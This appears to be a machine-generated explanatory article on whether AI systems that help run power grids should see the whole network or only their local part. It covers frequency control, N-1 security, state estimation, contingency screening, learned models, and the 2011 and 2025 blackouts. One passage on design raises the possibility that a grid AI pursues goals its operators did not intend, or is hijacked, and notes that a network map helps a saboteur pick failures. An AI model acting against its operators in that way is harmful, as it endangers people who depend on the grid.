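# Wide-area awareness or local-view control in the design of AI for infrastructure

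## How a power grid is run, and what withholding its map from an AI means

Wide-area awareness and local-view control differ in how much an automated system knows about the infrastructure it helps run. Under wide-area awareness, the system has a model of the whole network and current measurements from all over it. For a power grid, the model shows which lines, transformers and generators connect to which, and how much each can carry. Under local-view control, the system has only the measurements and controls of its own part. Electrical engineers have long faced this choice. Many grid devices have always worked from a local view, while control-room operators have spent decades trying to widen theirs. The choice has come up again because grid operators and utilities are bringing AI into operations and planning. Power grids are the best-documented case, since governments and regulators publish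 long investigations after large blackouts.

### The physics: balance, flows and voltage

North America has four large grids, called the Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec interconnections. *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from NERC, which sets the continent's reliability standards, treats each grid as one big machine. Its conventional generators all turn in step, and their common speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, nominally 60 hertz (cycles per second). Power lines store essentially no electricity, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The generators speed up and the frequency rises when they produce more than customers use, and both fall when they produce less. Large swings in frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades, and if the frequency falls far enough, automatic switches disconnect whole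 blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, which engineers call load shedding.

Once the grid settles, frequency is the same everywhere in an interconnection. A meter at any wall socket therefore gives some information about the balance of supply and demand across half a continent.

Operators mostly can't choose which lines alternating current flows through. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that power spreads over every available path between generators and customers, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (roughly, its opposition to alternating current).

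As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose two lines, A and B, connect some power plants to a city, and B has twice the impedance of A. If the plants send 300 megawatts (MW), 200 MW flows over A and 100 MW over B. Each line can safely carry 250 MW, so both are within their limits. If lightning then knocks out A, all 300 MW moves onto B at once, 50 MW over its limit. The metal heats up and expands, the line sags, perhaps into a tree, and the resulting short circuit takes B out too. In a real network, the 300 MW would spread over several other lines, some of which might belong to a different company, and any line that failed would push its load onto the remaining lines. This chain of failures is called a cascade. The cascade in August 2003 cut off power to an area with about 50 million people.

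Before the lightning strike, a meter on B would have shown 100 MW, or 40% of the limit. Nothing measurable at B gave any warning. To spot the problem, someone had to know that A exists, that it runs parallel to B, and how their impedances compare.

Voltage is the third quantity operators have to manage, and it behaves more locally than the other two. It depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Motors and transformers need reactive power to maintain their magnetic fields, and generators and banks of capacitors can supply it. Transmission lines supply it when lightly loaded and consume a lot of it when heavily loaded, so the need grows when the grid is already under strain. Reactive power also travels poorly over a heavily loaded grid, so the supply has to be close by. If it runs short, voltage sags and, in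 bad cases, collapses uncontrollably. Voltage that is too high can arc through insulation.

Trouble can also spread when a short circuit or the sudden loss of a generator knocks generators out of step with each other, sometimes within a few cycles (one cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second). The grid may then split into electrical islands, each with its own surplus or shortage of power.

### The N-1 rule and the people who apply it

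The industry's main defence against cascades is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to survive the loss of any single element at all times. In the two-line example, the 300 MW transfer breaks this rule even though both lines are within their limits, because losing A would overload B. The operator therefore has to limit the transfer to 250 MW while both lines are still working. After a failure, the operator has to secure the grid again, because the weakened grid has a new worst case. Under the policy in force in 2003, operators had at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive the next failure. The Task Force notes that a few areas, such as some dense cities, follow a stricter standard and can survive two simultaneous losses.

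Two kinds of organisation are responsible for all this. The first runs a control area, a territory in which one operator matches generation to demand in real time. NERC now calls this organisation a "balancing authority". North America had about 140 control areas in 2004. Above them were 18 reliability coordinators. Each coordinator watches a wide region and directs emergency operations across the control areas within it. The rules at the time required a coordinator to monitor its own region in detail, and the surrounding regions well enough to catch developing problems.

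Coordinators differ a lot in what they can make others do. In 2003, the Midwest's coordinator, MISO, covered 37 control areas and more than a million square miles. According to the Task Force, it had less authority over its members than its neighbour PJM had over its own, which arguably made it harder to keep the grid reliable day to day. The example is relevant to AI because it shows that a wide view can be separated from the power to act on it, as it long has been in human institutions.

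Compliance with reliability standards was also voluntary in 2003. The US Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005.

### Layers of control, from milliseconds to years

Several layers of control run a grid at once, and they differ in speed and in how much of the network they need information about. The time ranges in the four middle rows below come from NERC.

| Layer | Time scale | What it works from | What happens |
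|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds to seconds | Mostly current, voltage or frequency at the relay | Relays disconnect a faulty line, a machine at risk or a block of customers |
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Nothing (it is physics) | Spinning generators give up stored energy, which slows the fall in frequency |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds, starting within the first few | Frequency at the generator | Governors raise or lower each generator's output |
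| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | The area's frequency and its total exchange with neighbours | A control centre adjusts its generators |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Forecasts, reserves and studies of possible failures | Operators get reserves into place for the next failure |
| Planning | Up to years | A full network model and assumed future conditions | Companies build lines and plants, and engineers choose settings |

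Two of these layers are worth working through, because they show how much a controller can do with very few numbers.

Take primary control first. A governor is a speed controller on a generator, much like cruise control in a car. Its sensitivity, or "droop", is typically 5%, meaning that a frequency error of 5% (3 hertz) would call for the generator's entire output. Ignoring the small band of error to which governors don't respond, the change in output is

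$$\Delta P = P_{\max} \cdot \frac{60 - f}{3}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the generator's maximum output and $f$ is the measured frequency. So if frequency drops by 0.1 hertz, a 600 MW unit with room to spare adds 20 MW. It needs no message from anyone and no knowledge of what failed or where. The limitation is visible in the formula too: the extra output lasts only as long as frequency stays below 60. Governors can stop a fall, but they can't bring frequency all the way back.

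That job belongs to secondary control. Every few seconds, each balancing authority's computers calculate a number called the area control error, or ACE. Leaving out small corrections, it is

$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

Here $NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled net flows out of the area, $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency, and $B$ is a negative number that sets the area's share of the duty to support frequency. In an example from NERC, an area with $B$ at −50 MW per 0.1 hertz is scheduled to import 300 MW, but 310 MW is flowing in and frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. Inflows count as negative, so the first term is −10 MW. The second term contributes +5 MW, so ACE is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more even though frequency is high, because it is taking 10 MW that it didn't schedule and its duty to help lower frequency accounts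 for only 5 MW of that.

The ACE formula contains nothing about how the neighbours' networks are wired, or even the area's own. Dozens of organisations use it to keep the Eastern Interconnection in balance without each consulting a map of the whole. But ACE counts only totals at the border, so it could be zero in every area while some line in the middle is badly overloaded. Balancing supply and demand takes very little knowledge of the network, but whoever checks the N-1 rule needs a great deal.

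### Local, distributed and central control

The governor is an example of local control, which uses only measurements taken at the device's location and no messages from anyone else. In central control, one party collects measurements from across an area and sends out instructions. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) makes the same distinction between the first two layers of frequency control, with primary control coming from device-level systems and secondary control from a centralised one.

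Distributed control is a middle option between central and local control. Each party sees its own part of the network and exchanges a few numbers with its neighbours or with a coordinator. Neighbouring balancing authorities already do something close to this. Each controls its own area centrally, but for balancing, they mostly share agreed schedules and readings from shared meters at the border.

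Whether a part of the grid uses wide-area or local data depends largely on how fast it must act. A control centre typically polls its instruments every two to six seconds, which is far too slow to catch a short circuit that a relay must clear in a fraction of a second. Relays and governors would therefore have to act largely on their own, regardless of anyone's views on AI. Designers have more choice in the slower layers, where there is time to collect and process data from far away.

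### Four things an AI can have or lack

"Withholding the map" is a loose phrase, and a designer could mean at least four different things by it.

One kind of information is the network map, a static model of which elements connect to which, with their electrical properties and limits. In the two-line example, the map shows that A and B run in parallel, that B has twice the impedance, and that each can carry 250 MW. Another kind is live measurements, which show that 200 MW is on A and 100 MW is on B right now. Each is of little use alone. An AI with only the map can't tell whether today's transfer is a harmless 100 MW or a risky 300 MW. If it has only the measurements, it sees two numbers that look safe and has no reason to connect them.

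Together, they yield computed weak points, such as "if A fails, B will be 50 MW over its limit." These belong in a separate category because they can be shared without the data behind them. A coordinator who has the map could tell an AI to keep the transfer below 250 MW, and the AI could do so without ever learning that line A exists.

Authority to act, as distinct from knowledge, is the set of switches, generators or settings that the AI can change. An AI with all the knowledge above but no authority can only advise. An AI that controls the switch on line A and knows nothing else can still overload B by opening that switch at the wrong time.

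Existing tools already mix these in different ways. The US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has presented two AI assistants with quite different access to grid data. The first, aLLarMa, lets control-room staff ask plain-English questions about alarms and network data. EPRI describes the operational data as "securely segregated" from the large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that handles the questions, but the model also explains the results, so presumably some of the data reaches it that way. The second, Raphson, is for planning studies, and EPRI is designing it to cope with network models of 150,000 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect). It proposes a scope of work for an engineer to approve, then runs simulations and writes reports, using specialised AI agents for jobs like testing what happens when an element fails. Raphson would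 have about as complete a map as an AI could have, though in a planning office rather than a control room. Even there, it may not be fully separated from the live grid, because the tasks EPRI lists for one agent include checking how relays coordinate and updating their settings, and settings from a study can end up in the field.

Control rooms can use machine learning and still keep people in charge. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes decision-support systems that give operators insights and recommendations in real time.

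### The design question

The idea of limiting what an AI on the grid knows comes from thinking about domain-restricted systems, which are AIs that have one job and are supposed to stay within it. AI safety researchers worry that such a system might pursue goals its operators didn't intend, or that an intruder might take it over. In either case, what the system knows affects how much damage it could do on purpose. A grid that obeys the N-1 rule should survive the loss of any one element, so a saboteur would generally need to find a damaging combination of losses, which is much easier with a map. Computer security has a similar practice of giving each account only the access its task requires.

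Grid engineers tend to have the opposite instinct, because in their experience the consequences of a failure show up somewhere else, often in a neighbour's territory, and operators who can't see them coming can't prevent them. When the western United States was preparing to divide reliability coordination among several organisations, GridSME's *Reliability Coordination in Western Interconnection* (2018), a white paper for utility commissioners and policymakers, listed the wide-area view and the future of the shared system model among the greatest reliability concerns. That concern was about people with gaps in their view, but it seems to apply directly to software that does some of their work.

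Both sides are talking about the same information. To cut the transfer in time, an operator needs to know that B will overload if A fails. A saboteur needs the same knowledge to pick A as a target. So for an AI with a given job and authority to act, the question is whether withholding the map, the live measurements or the computed weak points reduces the risk of deliberate or misdirected harm by more than it increases the risk of ordinary failures the AI could have helped prevent.

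## How control rooms compute a wide-area picture

A control centre runs a chain of programs called the energy management system (EMS) to check whether one line would overload if another failed. The programs combine a stored network map with live readings to work out the current state of the grid, then test that state against possible failures one at a time. *JuliaGrid* (Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of the main steps.

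A small example with invented numbers illustrates the whole process. Three identical lines join buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle, and each can carry 120 MW. A power plant at bus 1 sends 150 MW to a city at bus 3, and nobody produces or uses power at bus 2. The route through bus 2 has twice the impedance of the direct line, so 100 MW flows on the direct line and 50 MW goes through bus 2, which keeps all three lines within their limits.

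### From meters to a current topology

The readings arrive through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). It polls substations for voltages, currents, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect equipment.

The stored map lists everything that could be in service. The topology processor, a program, uses the breaker positions to work out what is in service now. At each substation, it merges the parts connected by closed breakers into a single bus, and it drops any line whose breakers are open. If line 1–3 trips, the processor should remove it, and every later calculation will use only the two remaining lines. Even if the stored map is perfect, the network worked out from it goes out of date as soon as a breaker moves, unless the new position reaches the control centre.

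### State estimation

Some readings are always missing, and the rest contain errors. A state estimator therefore looks for the voltage magnitudes and angles at all the buses that together best fit the readings. The angle is how far the voltage wave at a bus is ahead of or behind the wave at a reference bus, and power flows from larger angles to smaller ones. With $n$ buses and the reference angle set to zero, there are $2n-1$ unknowns. Once the software has estimated them, it can calculate the flow on every line in the model, including lines with no meter.

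The usual method is weighted least squares:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_{i} \frac{\left(z_i - h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $x$ is a candidate state, $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter would read if $x$ were true, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ gives accurate meters more weight. The functions $h_i$ come from the current topology and the impedances of the lines, so this step can't run without a map. They are also nonlinear, so the software starts from a guess and improves it by repeatedly solving

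$$J^T R^{-1} J \,\Delta x = J^T R^{-1}\left(z - h(x)\right)$$

where $\Delta x$ is the correction to the guess, $J$ holds the sensitivity of each reading to each unknown, and $R$ holds the error variances $\sigma_i^2$.

This works only if the network is observable, meaning that a single state fits the readings best. A network is observable exactly when $J$ has rank $2n-1$, which means there are at least as many independent readings as unknowns. Having many meters doesn't guarantee this, since a hundred meters around one city can leave another city's voltages undetermined. A common rule of thumb is four readings per bus, and *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) reports between 3.2 and 4.6 at Hydro-Québec.

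When a network isn't observable, the software finds the "islands" that it can solve separately and joins them using pseudo-measurements. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013) describes these as stand-ins, such as generation schedules and load forecasts, which the estimator treats as readings from very inaccurate meters. Part of a wide-area picture may therefore depend on plans and forecasts instead of actual measurements.

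### Bad readings and wrong maps

Spare readings let the software catch errors. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the "DC approximation", which ignores losses and reactive power and makes the flow on a line proportional to the difference in angle between its ends:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance. In the triangle, this means that the flow on line 1–3 must equal the flows on 1–2 and 2–3 added together.

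Suppose each line has a meter, a fourth meter records the net power entering at bus 2, and all four have a typical error of 2 MW. The meter on line 1–3 sticks at 130 MW, while the others correctly read 50, 50 and 0. No state fits all four readings. The least-squares estimate is 120 MW on the direct line and 60 MW on each of the others, so one faulty meter distorts the estimate for all three lines. The gap between reading and estimate, called the residual, is 10 MW in size on every line, so the residuals don't yet show which meter is faulty.

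The software therefore divides each residual by the spread it would have if all the meters were working normally:

$$r_i^N = \frac{\left|z_i - h_i(\hat{x})\right|}{\sqrt{C_{ii}}}, \qquad C = R - J\left(J^T R^{-1} J\right)^{-1} J^T$$

This gives 8.7 for the faulty meter and 6.1 for the meters on the other two lines. If the largest value exceeds a threshold (say, 3), the software removes that meter's reading and estimates again. In this case, that recovers the correct values of 100, 50 and 50. Without the fourth meter, the values for all three lines would have tied at 8.7, and the software could have detected an error but not located it.

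If the topology is wrong, this test can reject good data. Suppose line 1–3 has tripped and all 150 MW now flows through bus 2, but the control centre never received the breaker's new position. The four meters correctly read 0, 150, 150 and 0. The model still contains line 1–3, so the readings don't fit it, and the software deletes the correct reading from that line's meter because it has the largest normalised residual. The other three readings then fit perfectly, and the estimate shows 300 MW on line 1–3, although the line is carrying no power.

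Real networks have more meters than this, so a wrong topology tends to make many readings look bad at once. *Diagnosis of Anomaly in the Dynamic State Estimator of a Power System* (2018) describes a method that uses this pattern. When the number of suspect readings passes a critical value, the method classifies the problem as an error in the model, not the meters. Experts must choose that value for each network.

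### What synchronised phasor measurements add

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the angle of a voltage or current as well as its magnitude, and timestamps each reading using a shared clock. SCADA readings come from slightly different moments, and the mismatch is one source of bad data. PMUs also report much more often, and some send 30 readings a second. If PMUs alone make a network observable, the estimation equations are linear, so the software can solve them in one step.

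If a PMU measures the currents on all the lines at its bus, software that has the lines' impedances can also calculate the voltages at their other ends. One PMU at bus 2 would therefore make the triangle observable. Most transmission systems still have too few PMUs to be observable this way. *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System* (Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a US system in which PMUs directly monitor about 133 of 1,493 buses, or 9%. Utilities usually place PMUs primarily for protection and stability monitoring, and only secondarily for state estimation.

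PMUs are good at showing that something has just happened. If line 1–3 trips, the angle between buses 1 and 3 triples, because 150 MW now has to cross twice the impedance that 100 MW crossed before. But the PMU readings look normal before the trip. *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*, a presentation by Mirheydar, an engineer at the US energy regulator FERC, states that a PMU can't detect that a grid is violating the N-1 rule. Detecting a violation requires calculating the effects of a failure that hasn't happened.

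### Contingency analysis

Contingency analysis starts from the estimated state, removes one element from the model, recalculates the flows and compares them with the limits. It then puts the element back and removes the next one. The thorough version solves the full alternating-current equations for every outage. A faster version uses line outage distribution factors. The factor $D_{k,l}$ is the share of line $l$'s flow that moves onto line $k$ when $l$ fails, so the new flow on $k$ is

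$$f_k' = f_k + D_{k,l}\, f_l$$

The factors depend only on the map. In the triangle, two-thirds of any transfer from bus 1 to bus 3 takes the direct line, and one-third goes through bus 2. The factor for line 1–2 when line 1–3 fails is the share on line 1–2, divided by the share that wasn't using the failed line:

$$D_{12,13} = \frac{1/3}{1 - 2/3} = 1$$

All of the lost flow moves onto line 1–2 because only one route is left. The new flow is 50 + 1 × 100 = 150 MW, which is 30 MW over the limit. Losing either line at bus 2 would also put 150 MW on the direct line. The grid therefore breaks the N-1 rule, even though no line is above 83% of its limit before an outage.

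For a transfer of $T$ megawatts, line 1–2 carries $T/3$ before the direct line fails and $T/3 + 2T/3 = T$ afterward. The operator therefore has to cut the transfer to 120 MW. The direct line then carries 80 MW and the route through bus 2 carries 40 MW. If any single line fails, the surviving route carries 120 MW.

Control-room software typically presents its results as ranked lists of limit violations or security margins, according to *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026), so operators don't read the factors themselves. A separate alarm program flags readings that have already crossed a limit and equipment that has changed status.

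### What a controller at bus 2 needs

An automated controller at bus 2 with only its own meters would read 50 MW on a line that can carry 120 MW and would have no sign of a problem.

To run the N-1 check on that line, the controller needs only the live flow on line 1–3 and the distribution factor from outside. A coordinator could send the flow every few seconds and the factor whenever the topology changes. With a flow of 100 MW and a factor of 1, the controller calculates 50 + 100 = 150 MW and can raise a warning. After the operator cuts the transfer, it calculates 40 + 80 = 120 MW and can clear the warning. It doesn't need the impedances, the other limits or the location of the plant.

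If the controller had the map, it could do without the outside number. As long as line 1–3 is in service, its flow equals the sum of the two flows at bus 2, so the controller could calculate the 100 MW from its own meters. A map can thus partly replace live measurements, which complicates any plan to withhold one and supply the other. This calculation is less useful in a large network, where most loops include lines that a local controller doesn't meter.

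### How the picture fails

Distribution factors are accurate only if the topology used to calculate them is accurate. Suppose there were a second direct line between buses 1 and 3, identical to the first. The factor for line 1–2 would then be 1/3, because the second direct line would pick up most of the lost flow. If the second line went out of service and nobody updated the factor, the controller at bus 2 would calculate 50 + 33 = 83 MW and find the grid secure, when the true figure would still be 150 MW. During the 2003 blackout, a monitoring tool at the Midwest's coordinator ran on outdated outage data in this way, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*.

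Leaving neighbouring networks out of the model causes a similar error. If line 1–3 belonged to another company and wasn't in the model, the software would show 50 MW passing through bus 2, and no contingency study would cover the loss of line 1–3, because the program can only remove elements in its model. Its list of violations would be empty, as it would be for a secure grid.

Sometimes the estimator's successive corrections never settle on an answer, a kind of failure the software can report. Bad readings or a wrong topology can cause it. Contingency analysis starts from the estimator's solution, so one missing line status can stop both programs. Operators still have raw readings, but they lose the warnings about what could fail next.

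An alarm program that stops running may give operators no notice, because their screens also show no new alarms on a quiet day. Someone has to monitor the program itself. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had no automatic way to do so when its alarm program failed on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. Control rooms fairly commonly lose parts of their energy management system (EMS). NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020* mentions 521 EMS events that organisations reported through a voluntary programme between October 2013 and April 2019.

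### Machine-learned state estimation

Researchers are trying to replace or speed up several of these programs with neural networks. In state estimation, the main attraction is that a trained network can fill gaps in the readings, because it has learned which states usually go with the readings it does have.

Moshtagh and colleagues did this with real data from their anonymous US utility. They generated 25,000 plausible load patterns from about 70 past snapshots of the grid and solved each one on the utility's network model. They then trained a neural network to estimate the voltages at all 1,493 buses from the PMU readings. On simulated cases not used in training, the better of their two versions had average errors of 0.2% in voltage magnitude and 0.04 degrees in angle. On five minutes of real PMU data, the errors rose to 0.4% and 0.85 degrees. That angle error exceeds the 0.573 degrees they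 derive from the industry's accuracy standard for PMUs. Each estimate took about 0.2 milliseconds.

Training on small variations around a single snapshot from that same afternoon reduced the angle error to 0.18 degrees. But that snapshot was also the reference for judging the estimates, so the setup guaranteed some of the improvement. The tests covered one topology, and outages and extreme events were left for future work.

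The trained network doesn't take the map as an input, but the researchers used the map to produce every training example, so the network's weights presumably contain a good deal of information about how the grid responds. Anyone who wants to withhold the map from such an AI would have to consider its training data as well as its live inputs.

GENCO, a model from IBM, Hydro-Québec and several universities, does take the map as an input. Puech and colleagues compared it with weighted least squares on simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses. On the two smallest grids, GENCO's typical error in voltage magnitude was up to ten times lower. On the larger ones it was less accurate than weighted least squares, though it held up better when readings were sparse or corrupted. GENCO also returned an estimate every time, and its errors were only about 11% larger than usual in cases where weighted least squares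 didn't converge.

*Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) reports that a learned estimator handled missing data well on small and medium-sized grids, but that its errors grew on large ones. The test set every reading at 15% of the buses to zero, as if the communication equipment there had failed.

### Machine-learned contingency screening

Faster methods are attractive for contingency analysis because the full calculation is repeated for each credible outage. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports that this takes about 12 milliseconds per outage on a 300-bus test grid, or roughly 3 seconds for all 268 credible outages. Larger grids, double failures and uncertain forecasts multiply the computation. Distribution factors take far less time, but they leave out voltage and reactive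 power.

One approach is to train a model on the intact grid and reuse it for every outage. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (Rahman and Kekatos, 2026) leaves the failed line in the model and cancels its effect with a fictitious transfer between its two ends. In the triangle, the direct line starts out carrying 100 MW, so the method adds a fictitious transfer of 100 MW from bus 1 to bus 3 and recalculates the flows. The line now carries 167 MW, so the method raises the transfer to 167 MW, and it repeats this until both settle at 300 MW. The fictitious power then all flows over the direct line, and the real 150 MW goes through bus 2, as it would if the direct line had failed. Each round cuts the remaining error by a third, because two-thirds of any transfer takes the direct line.

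On a synthetic Texas grid of 6,717 buses, the method converged within 20 rounds for every outage the researchers sampled, with errors close to those for the intact grid. It was much faster than the standard full calculation and slower than the DC approximation, though the learned model had the advantage of a powerful graphics processor while the conventional programs ran on ordinary processors. The smallest version of GENCO calculated flows 28 to 29 times faster than a conventional full solver on grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses, but at about half the speed of the DC approximation. On grids of up to 500 buses, it was at best about twice as fast as the full solver.

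Some of this work also bears on how much a model loses by using only local information. *PhyPro-FM* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls contingency analysis "inherently a highly global task", since a change at a remote generator can shift voltage angles everywhere. Its model therefore gives every bus a summary of the whole grid as well as information from its neighbours. For state estimation on local distribution grids, *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) concludes that distant information can help, depending on the grid's layout and the available data.

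Fast screening can be badly wrong when the grid enters unfamiliar conditions. Manoharan tested a screen that used distribution factors to decide which outages needed no further study. On a 1,354-bus grid under deliberately harsh conditions, about 34% of the outages it skipped would have overloaded a line, and adding a 10% safety margin made no difference. His alternative runs the full calculation on a random sample of outages and uses the results to decide how many of the rest it can skip. It allows some of the skipped outages to be unsafe, so it guarantees less than the N-1 rule. With a target of at most 15% unsafe outages among those skipped, the actual rate was about 1%, and the method avoided between 29% and 75% of the full calculations across three test grids.

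Instead of setting the generators on the 300-bus grid in the usual way, Manoharan also tried an automatic program that minimised cost and ignored the N-1 rule. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%, and the savings from his method fell to about 16%. So an automated controller can push a grid into conditions where the quick checks on its decisions are least reliable.

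Learned models have the same weakness, and it may not show in their output. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) reports independent tests of GENCO, LUMINA and Microsoft's GridSFM outside their training conditions. After training on thousands of examples from a 118-bus grid, GENCO was still more accurate than the DC approximation when the researchers added a line to the grid, but its error rose by up to 20 times. LUMINA doesn't take line impedances as inputs, so when the researchers made some lines six times longer, its proposed generator settings stayed the same while the correct ones changed. GridSFM still proposed settings when demand was 10% above the highest level for which any acceptable solution existed.

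A conventional solver would have failed to converge in that last case, and an operator could have treated the failure as a warning. The learned models return an answer with no measure of its error. GENCO always produces an estimate, which is useful when a few meters have failed but also removes one sign that the picture is wrong. Until these models can reliably measure their own error, a control room that relies on them will need to check at least a sample of their answers with a conventional solver.

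## The 2011 Southwest and 2025 Iberian blackouts

In the 2011 blackout in the southwestern United States, several operators lacked information that a neighbour already had. A wider view, used early enough, could probably have prevented the cascade. Poor visibility explains less of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The decisive part of that cascade took less than half a minute, and the way power plants automatically responded to voltage mattered at least as much as what anyone in a control room could see.

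### 2011: one line fails in Arizona

On 8 September 2011, power reached San Diego over three parallel routes. The southern route was a 500-kilovolt (kV) line from Arizona called Hassayampa–North Gila. The northern route consisted of five 230-kV lines, together called Path 44, that came in by way of the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third route ran between them, through lower-voltage networks belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility east of San Diego, and to a federal power agency. These networks served local customers, but they also carried some of the power bound for San Diego because they ran in parallel with the larger lines.

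At 15:27:39, a technician who had skipped a step while isolating equipment caused a short circuit that tripped the southern line. The line had been carrying 1,391 MW, well below its limit of about 1,800 MW. It had also tripped in July without causing a cascade.

This time, about 77% of the lost flow moved onto Path 44 and the other 23% went through the networks in the middle. Two of IID's transformers at the Coachella Valley substation jumped from 83% of their normal rating to 130%. IID had set the transformers' relays to disconnect them at 127%, and both tripped within 40 seconds.

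FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012) traces the remaining ten minutes. A third IID transformer, Ramon, stayed in service until 15:32:10. IID had meant to set its relay to act at 120% of the normal rating but set it at 207%, which delayed the trip by about four minutes. When the transformer tripped, voltage collapsed in the northern part of IID's network, and automatic switches cut off 444 MW of demand there. Further failures around Yuma, Arizona, pushed more current onto Path 44.

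An automatic scheme at San Onofre was set to cut Path 44 if its current stayed above 8,000 amps. The current was 5,900 amps after the first line failed and about 7,800 just before 15:38. Then a second automatic scheme, meant to relieve an overloaded line between IID and San Diego, shut down more than 400 MW of generation near the Mexican border. San Diego had to draw more power from the north, the current on Path 44 rose to as much as 9,500 amps, and the San Onofre scheme cut the path. San Diego, Yuma and part of Baja California blacked out in less than 30 seconds. The blackout affected 2.7 million customers, but more people than that lost power, because each electricity meter counts as one customer.

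### Models that stopped near the border

IID's live view of its neighbours ended one or two buses outside its own network. Its contingency analysis replaced everything beyond that with imaginary generators at the ends of the connecting lines, so it couldn't test the loss of a 500-kV line in Arizona. When the line tripped, IID's operators saw their transformers overload and the flow on a connecting line reverse, but they didn't know why.

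California's grid operator couldn't see that the Coachella Valley transformers had tripped, and the Mexican utility that served Baja California didn't know the 500-kV line was out. Arizona Public Service, which ran that line, had a state estimator and a contingency analysis program, but neither was working. Its operators relied instead on a manual of outages that engineers had studied in advance, and the manual didn't cover the loss of the line on a day when several generators were also out of service. At the federal power agency, the state estimator had stopped converging more than half an hour earlier, which disabled contingency analysis too, and the agency didn't tell anyone. The regional reliability coordinator's software was showing violations in the agency's area, but the coordinator didn't know that the agency couldn't see them.

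IID could have spotted the danger with very little outside data. Each Coachella Valley transformer went from about 125 to 195 megavolt-amperes (MVA, which for this purpose are close enough to MW) when the line failed. Working backward, each one picked up about 5% of the line's flow. With that distribution factor and a live reading of the flow, IID could have calculated

$$125 + 0.05 \times 1{,}391 \approx 195 \text{ MVA}$$

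and compared the result with the trip setting of about 191 MVA. But to work out the 5%, someone needed a model that contained both the 500-kV line and IID's 92-kV network. Most planners and operators in the region left their neighbours' equipment below 100 kV out of their studies, because reliability standards generally didn't cover it.

The coordinator's model included these transformers, but with half the impedance used in the region's planning model. That discrepancy changed their calculated loading by about 16%, while the real overload was only about 2% above the trip setting. A wide-area model can include the right equipment and still be too inaccurate to predict whether it will trip.

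The coordinator also saw more during the event than it acted on. One of its operators noticed the Coachella Valley transformers trip, but he was waiting for the 500-kV line to come back, which Arizona Public Service had told him would take minutes. The utility did not yet know that the voltage angles at the line's two ends had moved so far apart that a relay would have blocked the reconnection. The coordinator had two operators on shift in each of its two offices, and they were dealing with a flood of alarms and phone calls. The coordinator issued no instructions during the 11 minutes.

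### The warning 44 minutes earlier

IID got one useful warning. Forty-four minutes before the 500-kV line tripped, its contingency analysis showed that if either Coachella Valley transformer failed, the other would rise to about 139% of its normal rating, well past its trip setting. This result concerned IID's own equipment, so IID didn't need to see grid conditions in Arizona to get it. The remedy, starting more generation nearby, would also have reduced the overload when the line failed.

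The operator never saw the result. The program had no audible alarm or pop-up, so he would have had to open the right page and notice a colour code. But the investigators found no sign that he would have acted on it. IID had seen the same warning on several days that summer, and each time it planned to start gas turbines only after the first transformer failed. Its fastest turbines needed about ten minutes. On most days, a surviving transformer would have lasted long enough, but on at least two days, including 8 September, it would not have.

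The investigators also simulated an alternative in which generators near San Diego produced 600 MW more and those in Arizona 600 MW less. When the 500-kV line tripped in this simulation, the transformers reached only about 111% of their normal rating and stayed in service. This seems to be good evidence that a wider view could have prevented the blackout, but only if operators had used it before the line tripped, because afterward they had less than 40 seconds to save the transformers.

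Several of the investigators' recommendations concerned what operators could see outside their borders:

- Operators should share more real-time data and monitor any outside equipment that could significantly affect their own network.
- They should check that their state estimators and contingency programs include all the critical equipment, including equipment below 100 kV where it matters.
- Their plans for the next day and season should cover failures in neighbouring networks, and the effects of their own failures on neighbours.
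- An operator that loses its contingency analysis should promptly tell its neighbours and the coordinator.

Other recommendations had little to do with visibility. The investigators wanted operators to stop relying on remedies that take longer to carry out than the equipment can last, and to review relay settings that leave people no time to act. They also called for regular studies of automatic schemes like the one at San Onofre. None of the affected organisations, including the scheme's owner, had studied how it would affect the wider grid.

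### 2025: too much voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe in which excessive voltage drove the cascade. Excessive voltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia three weeks later, according to ENTSO-E (2026). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers the 472-page report in more detail.

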